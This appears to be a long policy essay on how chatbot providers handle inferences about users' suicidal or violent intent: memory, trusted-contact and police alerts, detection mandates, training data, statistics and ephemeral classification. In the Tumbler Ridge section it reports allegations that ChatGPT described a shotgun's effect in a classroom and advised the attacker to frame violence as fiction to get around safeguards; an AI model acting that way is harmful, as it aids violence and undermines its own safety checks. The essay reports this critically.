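Xu and colleagues built a tool called FENCE that lets users choose in advance which categories of information to protect. When FENCE detects a disclosure in one of those categories, the chatbot can use the information in that conversation, but nothing from the conversation enters memory unless the user makes an exception. Fifteen people tried it and described it as more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to support a strong conclusion.

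FENCE has the same difficulty as the ad system, because it must recognise distress in order to forget it. It would probably detect distress when a user writes that she is depressed, but might miss it in Karin's messages about a cat and a pension. The chatbot could then store what it inferred from them.

### The case for being remembered

Forgetting has drawbacks too. A user who has told a chatbot about an eating disorder may ask it six months later for a strict diet. If the chatbot has forgotten the disorder, it may supply a meal plan that does serious harm instead of responding with care. Someone whose child has died may not want to explain this every time family comes up. Cao and colleagues found that being remembered can also make people feel understood.

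OpenAI defends memory on more ordinary grounds, saying it saves people from introducing themselves again and makes answers more useful. *CIMemories* gives this some support, since models that revealed less about users tended to do their tasks less well. A rule that wiped all personal information after each conversation would make chatbots worse for people who depend on them, including people with chronic illnesses who have a lot to explain.

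But these benefits come mostly from what users have told the system, and the strict rule applies to what the system has inferred. The user with the eating disorder disclosed it and could ask the chatbot to remember it. The rule would stop the chatbot from storing its own suspicion that a user has an eating disorder. Such a suspicion is more likely to be wrong than a disclosure, and the user may never have wanted anyone to form it. The rule would also prevent some useful warnings, especially for people who never mention their problem.

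Users who want an AI to remember them also don't necessarily want that memory used for advertising. OpenAI lets users keep memory on but exclude it from advertising. Since the two uses can be separated so easily, any claim that one purpose, such as "personalisation", has to cover both is weaker.

The compatibility rule could allow Karin's chatbot to remember the inference if she agreed. But asking "Shall I remember that you may be suicidal?" would be a cruel way to tell her what it had inferred. The chatbot could instead ask whether she would like it to remember that she has been sleeping badly. This memory would contain only what she said, which she can recognise and correct.

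## Telling staff, relatives or police about a user at risk

The strict rule that a chatbot must discard what it infers about Karin is hardest to defend if she really is suicidal, because following it could lead to her death. Suppose she ignores the helpline number and goes back to asking about her pension. Her sister lives twenty minutes away and would come at once if she knew. The rule forbids anyone to tell the sister, because the chatbot drew the inference only to decide how to answer Karin.

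Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody alerted the family. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

### How far the original purpose stretches

A provider that suspects a user is suicidal can change the AI's answer, show a helpline number, have an employee read the conversation, alert a relative or call the police. Each option leaves the user with less control over what happens next than the one before it.

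A gentler answer and a helpline number both serve the purpose of answering Karin. The number also leaves her to decide whether to tell a counsellor, who will learn about her only if she calls.

Human review serves the same purpose only while it checks the AI's reply. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a policy that goes further. Trained staff read flagged conversations and decide whether the user has broken the company's rules, might commit violence or needs further investigation. They can also dismiss the flag.

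Since May 2026, adult users of ChatGPT have been able to name a friend or relative for OpenAI to alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process. The contact must accept the role within a week. If the system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way, without details from the chat.

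An alert is a new purpose, but Karin would have agreed to it and named the person to be alerted, and she could opt out at any time. The strict rule could allow it if the system ran a separate check for the alert, with its own threshold. A relative is also well placed to recognise a false alarm. Karin's sister, for example, could explain that she has the cat because Karin is moving to Canada. But the feature doesn't help people who have nobody to name.

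For teenagers with linked accounts, OpenAI may notify a parent of signs of acute distress. The teenager might not have chosen to tell that parent, and in some families the parent is the cause of the distress. If the company detects an imminent threat to a teenager's life and can't reach a parent, it may contact the police, according to the news report *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*.

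Calling the police uses the inference for a separate purpose, even if the provider means well, and Karin can't call the officers off once they are on their way.

### Harm to others and harm to oneself

On 26 August 2025, the day Raine's parents sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company explained that human reviewers might refer a user to the police over an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Its April 2026 policy again provides for police referrals only when other people are at risk.

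One reason to treat threats to others differently from suicide risk is that the intended victim isn't part of the conversation and can't take precautions against a plan they know nothing about. A suicidal user is already talking to the system, which can keep offering help. But in the United States about twice as many people die by suicide as by homicide, so the policy uses its gentler steps for the risk that causes more deaths.

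The distinction also breaks down when a user threatens both themselves and others. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) describes a 36-year-old Brazilian who, according to the police, discussed with ChatGPT killing his eight-year-old son, carrying out attacks and taking his own life. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI'ı harekete geçirdi* (Manşet Haber, 2026) attributes his release to delays in the investigation, so it did not clear him.

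The chatbot's missing replies matter because a frightening sentence can be an answer to a leading question, or a line in a story the chatbot helped to write. A company that tells the police about a user needs to hand over enough of the conversation for them to judge it, which makes the report more accurate but also reveals more about the user.

Another referral led to a conviction. A Florida man told ChatGPT that he would wait for his former girlfriend outside her gym with flowers and shoot her if she rejected him. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that he had also called and texted her repeatedly and sent her photographs of his guns. He pleaded guilty to charges including aggravated stalking and avoided prison. The police could check the conversation against his actions.

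OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that the company did not publish how many led to arrests, which countries they concerned, or how many conversations they came from. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of the year. The periods differ, but OpenAI now seems to volunteer user data far more often than governments make emergency requests for it. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027.

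Less is known about other companies. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) examined four developers' websites in December 2025 and found self-harm policies at OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek but none at xAI, which makes Grok. When the researchers questioned the chatbots, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok all said they would offer crisis resources. But a chatbot's account of its maker's procedures is poor evidence, as the study acknowledges.

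People could also abuse police referrals. Futurism asked how OpenAI would stop "swatters", who could pose as someone else, type violent threats and have armed police sent to that person's home. Human reviewers might not catch this, because the threats would look real.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school, where police found her dead, apparently by suicide. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* gives this account, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

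OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered both a ban and a police referral. They banned her but did not tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI then required for a referral. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who come back missed her second account, which the company found only after her name became public.

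Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen staff reviewed the account, some wanted to contact Canadian police, and OpenAI's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm that litigates against OpenAI, but CP24 (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had considered a referral.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria. A user no longer had to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before the company treated the danger as imminent. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would report the June 2025 account. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds its detectors use.

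*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the Canadian minister Solomon asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and decide again whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Canada's AI safety institute gained access to the company's protocols in April, according to *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (meadowlakeNOW, 2026).

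In September, the American magazine *Mother Jones* published what it described as the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, without describing its sources. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) summarises the main allegations, which are that ChatGPT vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, then asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). OpenAI also faces several lawsuits over the shooting, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026).

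Commentators disagreed about the remedy. Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, argued in May that Canada should require AI companies to report danger, as it requires banks to report suspicious transactions. Companies now set their own thresholds for reporting and face no legal penalty for getting them wrong. The law professor Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, would rather companies be more open about what they do than report more of their users.

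The Tumbler Ridge case is strong evidence against an absolute single-purpose rule. The detector flagged a user who went on to kill, trained people read what she had written, and some of them wanted to warn the police. An absolute rule would have forbidden the warning even if all of them had wanted to give it.

The case is weaker evidence for a low reporting threshold. We know about this account because of what its owner did later. To judge the threshold, we would also need to know how many other users OpenAI had banned over violent conversations and how few of them ever hurt anyone. It is also unclear what the police would have done with a report almost eight months before the attack. The ban may have made things worse in one respect, since it led her to use another account that OpenAI didn't connect with the first.

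Solomon's request to reopen all the old flags for the police raises a separate problem, because it would put a year's worth of labels to a new use. Reviewers had assessed those flags under the old criteria, perhaps often only to decide whether to ban the user. A message from ten months ago is also poor evidence of imminent danger. Reviewing only the few most serious cases again would be easier to justify.

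Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Lawyers can dispute whether a private chatbot is a hosting service. The duty would not cover Karin in any case, because suicide is not a crime in the Netherlands.

### Laws that require detection

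American states have mostly legislated about suicide. Nearly a dozen now require operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal expression and direct users to crisis services, according to Hanson's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. State attorneys general usually enforce these laws, but individuals can also sue in California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. The protocol must include referring those users to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals they made, without personal details. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define them.

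Hanson knows of no widely validated and highly accurate method of predicting suicide outside clinical settings. One reason is Keskin's pilot, in which a model answered a passive remark about death with a lecture on dying. Connecticut's SB 5 instead refers to "clinical best practices and expertise", which may be no clearer. Some laws cover only what users express, but Oregon's SB 1546 also covers their intent to harm themselves. The operator can detect an intent that Karin never stated only by inferring it.

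The detection mandates conflict with health-privacy law. Washington and Connecticut treat a conclusion about someone's mental state as health data and restrict its use, often by requiring consent. If a user in Seattle refuses to let the chatbot assess her mental health, the operator may have to choose which law to risk breaking. The operator could argue that it cannot lawfully provide the service without detection. That argument would cover referring her to a crisis line, but not permanently flagging her account.

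The conflict is smaller if the system does only what SB 243 requires. The operator must show the referral to the user but doesn't have to tell her family or the police. For the annual report, the system can add one to a running total whenever it shows a referral, without recording who saw it.

Referral totals will be hard to interpret. Hanson expects missed cases of passive suicidal thinking to make them inaccurate. An operator can also double its total by lowering the detection threshold, so referrals may rise without any increase in distress. A company that fears a lawsuit over a missed case has a reason to lower the threshold, since showing a helpline number needlessly does it little harm.

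### The therapist's duty to warn

Supporters of mandatory reporting often compare AI companies with therapists. The leading case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, began in 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and two months later he killed her.

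In 1976, the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. A dissenting judge predicted that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that therapists would have more of them committed to hospitals.

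The case supports an exception to the strict rule. Medicine protects confidences more firmly than any chatbot company does, yet it lets a therapist break one to save a third party. A therapist can also explain this exception at the first appointment, so the patient can agree to it.

But the therapist knows the patient's name and history and can ask another question before deciding. An AI company has text that may be fiction, often from someone it can't identify with certainty. The psychologist also learned of the threat while treating Poddar, whereas a company searches hundreds of millions of people's conversations for threats. A duty to act on a threat one hears doesn't automatically justify searching for threats. OpenAI's looser criteria depart further from *Tarasoff*, since they don't require the company to know who is in danger.

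The duty also fits threats to others much better than Karin's case. In *Bellah v. Greenspoon* (1978), a California appeal court refused to extend it to suicide risk, holding that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn the parents of a patient who later killed herself. The court thought confidentiality should give way to prevent violence to others, but not whenever patients might harm themselves.

Some evidence suggests that the dissenting judge was right. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared American states before and after they adopted such laws and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Patients who expect a report may hide their violent thoughts, and therapists may avoid asking about them. The estimate could be wrong, because the laws' effect is hard to separate from other causes of crime that differ between states, but it is a reason not to assume that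 more reporting means fewer deaths.

### Samaritans Radar and Facebook

The Samaritans Radar app tried to save lives by alerting friends, instead of professionals, to worrying tweets. Unlike with ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, the recipients of alerts signed themselves up. The app looked for phrases such as "help me" and "need someone to talk to", which people also use about homework and football. Samaritans argued that the tweets were public anyway. The UK's Information Commissioner later concluded that the app had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with data protection law.

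Facebook's system has lasted longer. In November 2017, the company announced that it would use AI to look for signs of suicide risk in posts and live videos. Comments from friends, such as "Are you ok?", helped the system identify worrying posts. Human reviewers then decided whether to send the user advice or contact emergency services. Facebook left out the European Union because of data protection law there.

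A year later, Mark Zuckerberg said that first responders had reached about 3,500 people with the company's help. This probably saved some of their lives. But Facebook did not publish how many had been in danger or what happened to them afterwards, so we can't tell from the figure how often the visits helped. *The New York Times* obtained four police reports on such visits. In one, a woman told the officers that she wasn't suicidal, but they insisted that she go to hospital anyway.

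Marks (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction*, objected that Facebook was making medical predictions in secret, without the testing or confidentiality that medicine requires. He warned that this could lead to needless hospital stays and violent encounters with the police. Facebook's users had at least posted where their friends could see it, whereas Karin was writing to an AI at night and had told nobody else.

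### What a police visit can cost

The danger of a visit depends on who comes. In the United States, about a fifth of the people police shoot dead show signs of mental illness, according to *The Washington Post*'s database. Most visits end peacefully, and Dutch police are much less likely to shoot than American police, but even a peaceful visit can humiliate someone in front of the neighbours.

A visit may also lead to an involuntary hospital stay. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied such stays in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where some doctors commit patients much more readily than others. Patients are assigned to doctors largely by chance, so the researchers could compare similar people. In cases where doctors might disagree, being committed nearly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months. The result doesn't apply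 to people whom any doctor would commit. But a user like Karin, whom a detector flags on faint evidence, is quite likely to be a borderline case.

Helplines rarely involve the police, for similar reasons. Counsellors on the American 988 line involve emergency services in fewer than 2% of calls, even though they can talk to the caller first. A company that relied on its detector would have much less information, and most of the visits it requested could be to people who were not at risk.

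Some people will also hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot that might report them, as Blanchard and Farber's interviewees hid theirs from therapists. In the earlier example of a million users, 1,500 were at risk. If talking to the chatbot and seeing a helpline number would save 15 of them in a year, but the prospect of a police visit made a third of the 1,500 keep quiet, about five of those 15 might die. The visits would then have to save more than five people to reduce deaths overall, before counting any harm to the nearly 10,000 people visited by mistake. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for a chatbot.

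The balance is different for threats to others, because would-be attackers who stop confiding in a chatbot also lose its help with planning. But many people who write about violence are frightened by their own thoughts. *New mothers' thoughts of harm related to the newborn* (Fairbrother and Woody, 2008) reports that nearly half of the new mothers studied had had unwanted thoughts of deliberately hurting their baby. Such thoughts are usually harmless, and a mother who confesses them needs reassurance, which she may not seek if she has heard that the company reports people.

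The case for telling the police is therefore strongest when a trained reviewer finds a specific threat to another person, especially if the user has acted on it, as the man in Florida had. For someone like Karin, calling a sister she has chosen in advance would be much less risky than calling the police and might well help more. If she hasn't named anyone, the provider can still ask whether she would like to call someone.

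## Reuse to train detectors, do research and publish statistics

A chatbot has to detect that something is wrong before it can ask Karin whether she would like to call someone, and developers train it to do this partly on the conversations of earlier users in distress. Hanson writes that developers need massive amounts of real-world data to train an accurate suicide detector. The strict rule would let a provider use its inferences about those earlier users to answer them, but not to train the system to detect Karin's distress. The rule could therefore make the chatbot worse at answering users in distress, although answering the user is the one use it is meant to permit.

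Invented conversations are only a partial substitute for real ones. If the characters were as forthcoming as those Wang and colleagues simulated, a detector's training data would include few examples of users who reveal little about themselves, such as someone who mentions only her pension and her cat.

The old labels are also less useful for training than they seem, because a new detector trained on them copies the old detector's mistakes, including treating every user it missed as fine. To do better, people have to read and relabel a sample of conversations, including unflagged ones. This lets strangers read more users' conversations than checking Karin's flag would.

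### Four reuses and whom they can affect

The table assumes that the provider first removes names and account details.

| Reuse | Does the result concern an identifiable person? | Can it affect that person? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a detector | The training examples may. The finished detector usually doesn't, because it only produces scores. | Only if she returns and it scores her new messages, as it would anyone's |
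| Training the chatbot | The examples may, and so may the finished model, which can repeat rare passages. | Yes, if someone gets it to repeat what she wrote |
| Checking for bias | The test data may, and they link her risk to a trait such as ethnicity. The error rate for each group doesn't. | Not through the error rates, but a leak could reveal two sensitive facts about her |
| Counting | Not if the group is large | Not directly, though in a small group people may work out who she is |

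Training the chatbot is riskier than training a detector because a chatbot produces text. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data, some of which appeared in only one document. A provider could reduce this risk by using Karin's conversation to train only a separate detector, but this isn't possible if the chatbot is itself the detector.

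OpenAI trained ChatGPT itself to recognise distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians helped, partly by writing model answers and rating replies. On a test of over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of reply 91% of the time, up from 77%. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* notes that error rates on its new mental health tests, built around hard cases, do not represent ordinary traffic. The company had to examine real conversations to find out how often the chatbot failed users, and it estimated that unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm in those conversations had fallen by 65%. OpenAI defined what counted as satisfactory, and its clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the exact improvement is uncertain.

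### Counting people in distress

In the same post, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the first figure is over a million people a week (TechBriefly, *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, 2025) and the second is about 560,000.

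OpenAI reached these figures by writing detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like, asking outside experts to review its definitions, and estimating how often real conversations fitted them. The post does not give the number of conversations examined or the detection system's error rates. OpenAI warns there that the estimates may change materially and that the system has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. Karin would not be in the 0.15%, because nothing she wrote was explicit.

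False alarms can badly distort a count of something rare. In the earlier example, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flagged 11,335 of a million users, of whom only 1,350 were at risk. A provider that published the share flagged would report 1.13% instead of the true 0.15%. If it knows the error rates, it can correct the count:

true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

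In this example, the formula is (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.0015, which gives the right answer of 1,500 people. But if the provider believed the specificity was 99.1%, the formula would give about 2,620. A count can therefore be accurate even when most individual flags are wrong, provided someone has measured the error rates very carefully. The provider doesn't need to keep a flag on anyone's account to produce the count.

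Anthropic designed its research so that staff would not have to read users' conversations. For a study published in June 2025, it randomly sampled 4,459,238 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai and analysed them with a tool described in *Clio*. The tool uses a language model to summarise each conversation without identifying details, groups similar summaries, and shows analysts descriptions of the groups that are large enough.

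Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that about 130,000 of the conversations Anthropic studied, or 2.9%, were "affective", a category that includes counselling, coaching and companionship. Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations, usually for safety reasons, and Anthropic found that people typically sounded more positive by the end. The study measured only the feelings people expressed, so it can't show that they felt better the next day.

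Anthropic drew these inferences to study how people use Claude. A strict rule that applied only to existing labels would allow this, because each new inference served only the purpose Clio drew it for. The rule would also allow a provider to search its stored conversations for suicidal users again and train a model on the results. Preventing that would require limits on new inferences too. European law is lenient about whether statistics and research are compatible with the purpose for which data were collected, but using health data still requires an exception under Article 9.

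### What privacy steps can protect

Removing identifiers works badly for conversations. One method HIPAA allows is to strip out 18 kinds of identifier, but Hanson notes that this often removes context a detector needs. Another is to have an expert judge whether the risk of identifying someone is small enough. That can preserve more detail, but language models are good at recognising people from unusual combinations of facts.

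Even if the provider removes Karin's name from her conversation, her manager might recognise her, because it still describes a bookkeeper with late accounts whose sister has taken the cat. If the provider also removes the job, the pension and the cat, a detector has almost nothing left to learn from, because those details were the signs it would be trained to detect.

Totals are safer, but small ones can reveal individuals. Suppose Karin's employer provides the chatbot and receives a weekly count of staff who seem distressed. If the count falls from three to two the week she leaves, her manager can guess that she was one of the three.

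Differential privacy protects against this by adding random noise to results. It guarantees that including or excluding one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, the probability can rise by at most about 10.5%. For a simple count, the standard method would then add or subtract about 10 people on average. That hardly affects a total of a million, but it obscures the employer's count of three.

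Developers can also add noise while training a model, but this tends to reduce accuracy most on rare cases, which are the ones a suicide detector has to find. Even perfect anonymity protects only the people in the data, since it doesn't restrict how anyone uses the trained model.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line, an American charity, has offered support by text message since 2013. In 2016 its website invited researchers to apply for access to conversations with identifying details removed, and promised never to share them for commercial use ("Never ever ever"). In *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*, Reierson (2024), a former volunteer who now campaigns for reform of the charity, found that the promise had disappeared from the website by the end of July 2017. Reierson also reports that Crisis Text Line formed Loris.ai,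 a for-profit company run by the same person as the charity, that November. In January 2018 the charity licensed the conversations to Loris, which planned to use them to build customer service software.

The charity's income in 2017 was only $2.6 million, and its board worried about long-term funding, according to Mashable's *Crisis Text Line tried to monetize its users*. Even boyd, who had been on the board from the start, admits in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) that the news would have been outrageous to anyone who didn't know the background.

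Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022, and the charity ended it three days later. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that the charity had asked Loris to delete the data and said Loris had not accessed it since early 2020.

In *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”*, the charity's chief executive, Trujillo (2025), replies that it never made money from personally identifiable information and gained nothing financially from sharing data with Loris. Texters had to accept a privacy policy before each conversation. But WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* calls identifiability a distraction, and asks whether people would have kept texting if the charity had told them about the customer service tool. None of these accounts describes a texter whom Loris identified or harmed. The case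 is still a good example of a broken expectation, because the charity had explicitly promised not to do this.

A prohibited-use rule that listed only advertising would have allowed the licence. The compatibility rule would probably have forbidden it, because comforting someone in a crisis has little to do with calming an annoyed customer. But if the conversations had been truly anonymous, neither rule would have applied under European law. Trujillo writes that the charity required Loris to return or delete any data, but does not mention models, which keep what they have learned from data even after the data are deleted.

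Some secondary uses of these conversations were easier to defend. In March 2020, for example, during the first lockdowns, the charity noticed that more people were texting about isolation and anxiety but suicidal thoughts were less common. Such findings can help health services prepare without singling anyone out.

### Tying a model to its purpose

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want purpose limitation to cover models and anonymised training data. In their main example, psychiatric patients donate voice recordings to a hospital, which trains a model to detect depression and anxiety. An insurer then obtains the model and runs it on people who phone its hotline. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not prevent the hospital from passing it on. The GDPR does protect the callers, but anyone who refuses consent may not get insurance.

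Under their proposal, people could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes its training data was collected for. Anyone who trained a model on an anonymised dataset would have to prove what those purposes were. Developers would also assess how others might misuse a model, and register it publicly if the risks were high. An authority would have to approve the open release of a high-risk model, and could instead require hosted access, where the developer runs the model and controls who may use it.

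The proposal is meant partly to protect trust, since patients may stop donating data if insurers can benefit from the data. It also addresses the power a model gives its owner over people who never contributed a recording, few of whom could discover or prove a misuse. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want controls on possessing and transferring models, not just on each use. Shortly before the AI Act was final, they criticised it for regulating high-risk uses while leaving the transfer of models largely unregulated.

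A common objection to purpose limitation is that developers can't foresee every useful purpose. *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) answers that they can ask people for consent when a new purpose arises. But a provider that has properly anonymised Karin's data can no longer find her to ask, and her consent would not protect other people when someone later uses the model on them.

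Purpose limitation is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because a chatbot's stated purpose of "answering questions" would cover an insurer's question about an applicant. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier consider the GDPR's compatibility factors too vague and suggest looking at lists of permitted and prohibited purposes. The proposed European Health Data Space had such lists, and ruled out using health data to exclude people from insurance. They leave open whether a new purpose must match the original or only be compatible with it. A list would be clearer than those factors, but it would make their proposal more like the prohibited-use rule.

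The insurer may not need the hospital's model. Researchers have already used general-purpose language models to assess suicide risk with only a prompt, and an insurer could do the same with its customers' messages. A direct ban on using mental health inferences to price insurance would cover both the hospital's model and a prompted general-purpose one. Purpose limits on models are more useful for specialised detectors, because their purpose is easy to state and they may recognise indirect signs better, having been trained on real crises.

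### The European rule on correcting bias

Suppose that 75 of the 1,500 users at risk in the earlier example belong to an ethnic minority, and that the detector finds only 60% of these 75 but 90% of the others. It misses 30 of the 75, yet its overall sensitivity is still 88.5%. The provider can discover this gap only if it knows which users belong to the minority. It must either ask users their ethnicity or infer it, which would be another sensitive inference.

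The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which is separate from the unfinished changes to the GDPR, made such checks easier in July 2026. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this to providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system) of all AI systems and models, if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The law declares finding and correcting such bias a substantial public interest, which is one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR.

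The European Union attached six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and security measures include pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
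- Its records explain why it strictly needed the data.

The European Commission wanted to require only that the data be necessary. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping "strictly necessary", and lawmakers restored it, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) still lists special-category data among the areas where the law weakens or complicates safeguards.

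Article 4a is strict about what happens to data after a bias check but not about where the data come from. Karin's provider could use her label in a check if it also met the GDPR's requirements, but it could not pass the label to anyone else and would have to delete it afterwards. The ban on outside access makes it difficult for independent researchers to repeat the check. Because correcting bias may involve retraining the detector on more examples, a provider might describe ordinary product development as bias correction. The article also does not require anyone to look for bias.

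### Consent that users can withdraw

A provider could ask users to donate their conversations. Some would probably agree, like the interviewees who told Kwesi and colleagues that they hoped to help others. Crisis Text Line lets texters change their minds by sending DELETE. Hanson cites a Vermont bill, H 814, as an example of laws that require revocable consent for sensitive data.

Hanson warns that the resulting datasets may leave out the people who matter most for recognising self-harm. Suppose half of the 1,500 users at risk speak openly about suicide and half only hint at it. If 80% of the open users consent but only 20% of the guarded ones do, the provider gets 600 open conversations and 150 guarded ones. Guarded users like Karin then supply only a fifth of the training data, although they are half of those at risk. The provider could give their conversations more weight in training,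 but it can't learn about signs that appear only in conversations it never receives.

Withdrawing consent also works better for stored data than for models. Under the GDPR, withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. Removing one person's influence from a trained model may require retraining it. A provider could delete Karin's conversation at once and leave it out of the next detector's training data, while still using the current detector, which was trained on it.

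The timing of the request also matters, because someone in a crisis cannot easily consider what a company may do with her words. The provider could wait until Karin has recovered, but it would have to keep a record of her crisis to know whom to ask. Asking everyone at sign-up would avoid the need for this record, but people would be deciding about conversations they have not yet had.

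## Ephemeral classification: using an inference and keeping no record of it

Ephemeral classification means drawing an inference, acting on it at once and keeping no record of it. This comes close to enforcing the strict rule by engineering, because an inference that no longer exists can't be used for a second purpose. If the provider keeps no record of Karin's crisis, it has no record to sell, leak or train on. An advertising system could still read the inference before it disappears, so the provider also has to control which programs have access to it.

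### One message, step by step

At 3:10 a.m., Karin replies to a suggestion that she keep a sleep diary by writing that she isn't planning that far ahead. The provider's server loads her message and the earlier ones in the conversation into working memory, which the computer constantly overwrites and which empties when the power goes off.

The detector gives this text a score of 0.5, on an invented scale where 0 means no sign of risk and 1 means an explicit statement. The provider has set thresholds of 0.4 for a gentler reply and 0.7 for a helpline number. The server therefore prompts the chatbot to answer gently and ask how she is, but not to add the number. After the chatbot replies, the server discards the score, and the detector starts afresh with her next message.

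Ephemeral classification discards the inference but not necessarily the conversation it came from. If the provider stores the conversation, it can run the detector on the text again later (re-inference), so the design protects users best when the provider also deletes the text soon.

### Where a trace can survive

Discarding the score is easy, but other parts of the system may have recorded it or its effects.

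| Place | What can remain |
|---|---|
| Logs | The score, or a line showing that the rule for gentle replies ran at 3:10 |
| Caches | The model's activations for the conversation, which a server may keep for a while to save computing them again |
| Routing records | The name of the model that replied, if the system sends worrying messages to a special one |
| Written reasoning | A sentence such as "the user may be suicidal", if the chatbot reasons in words before it replies |
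| The reply | A helpline number in Karin's chat history, which anyone with her phone can read |
| Staff review or a ban | A case file, or an account that no longer works |
| Backups | A copy of any of these, made before the system deleted the original |

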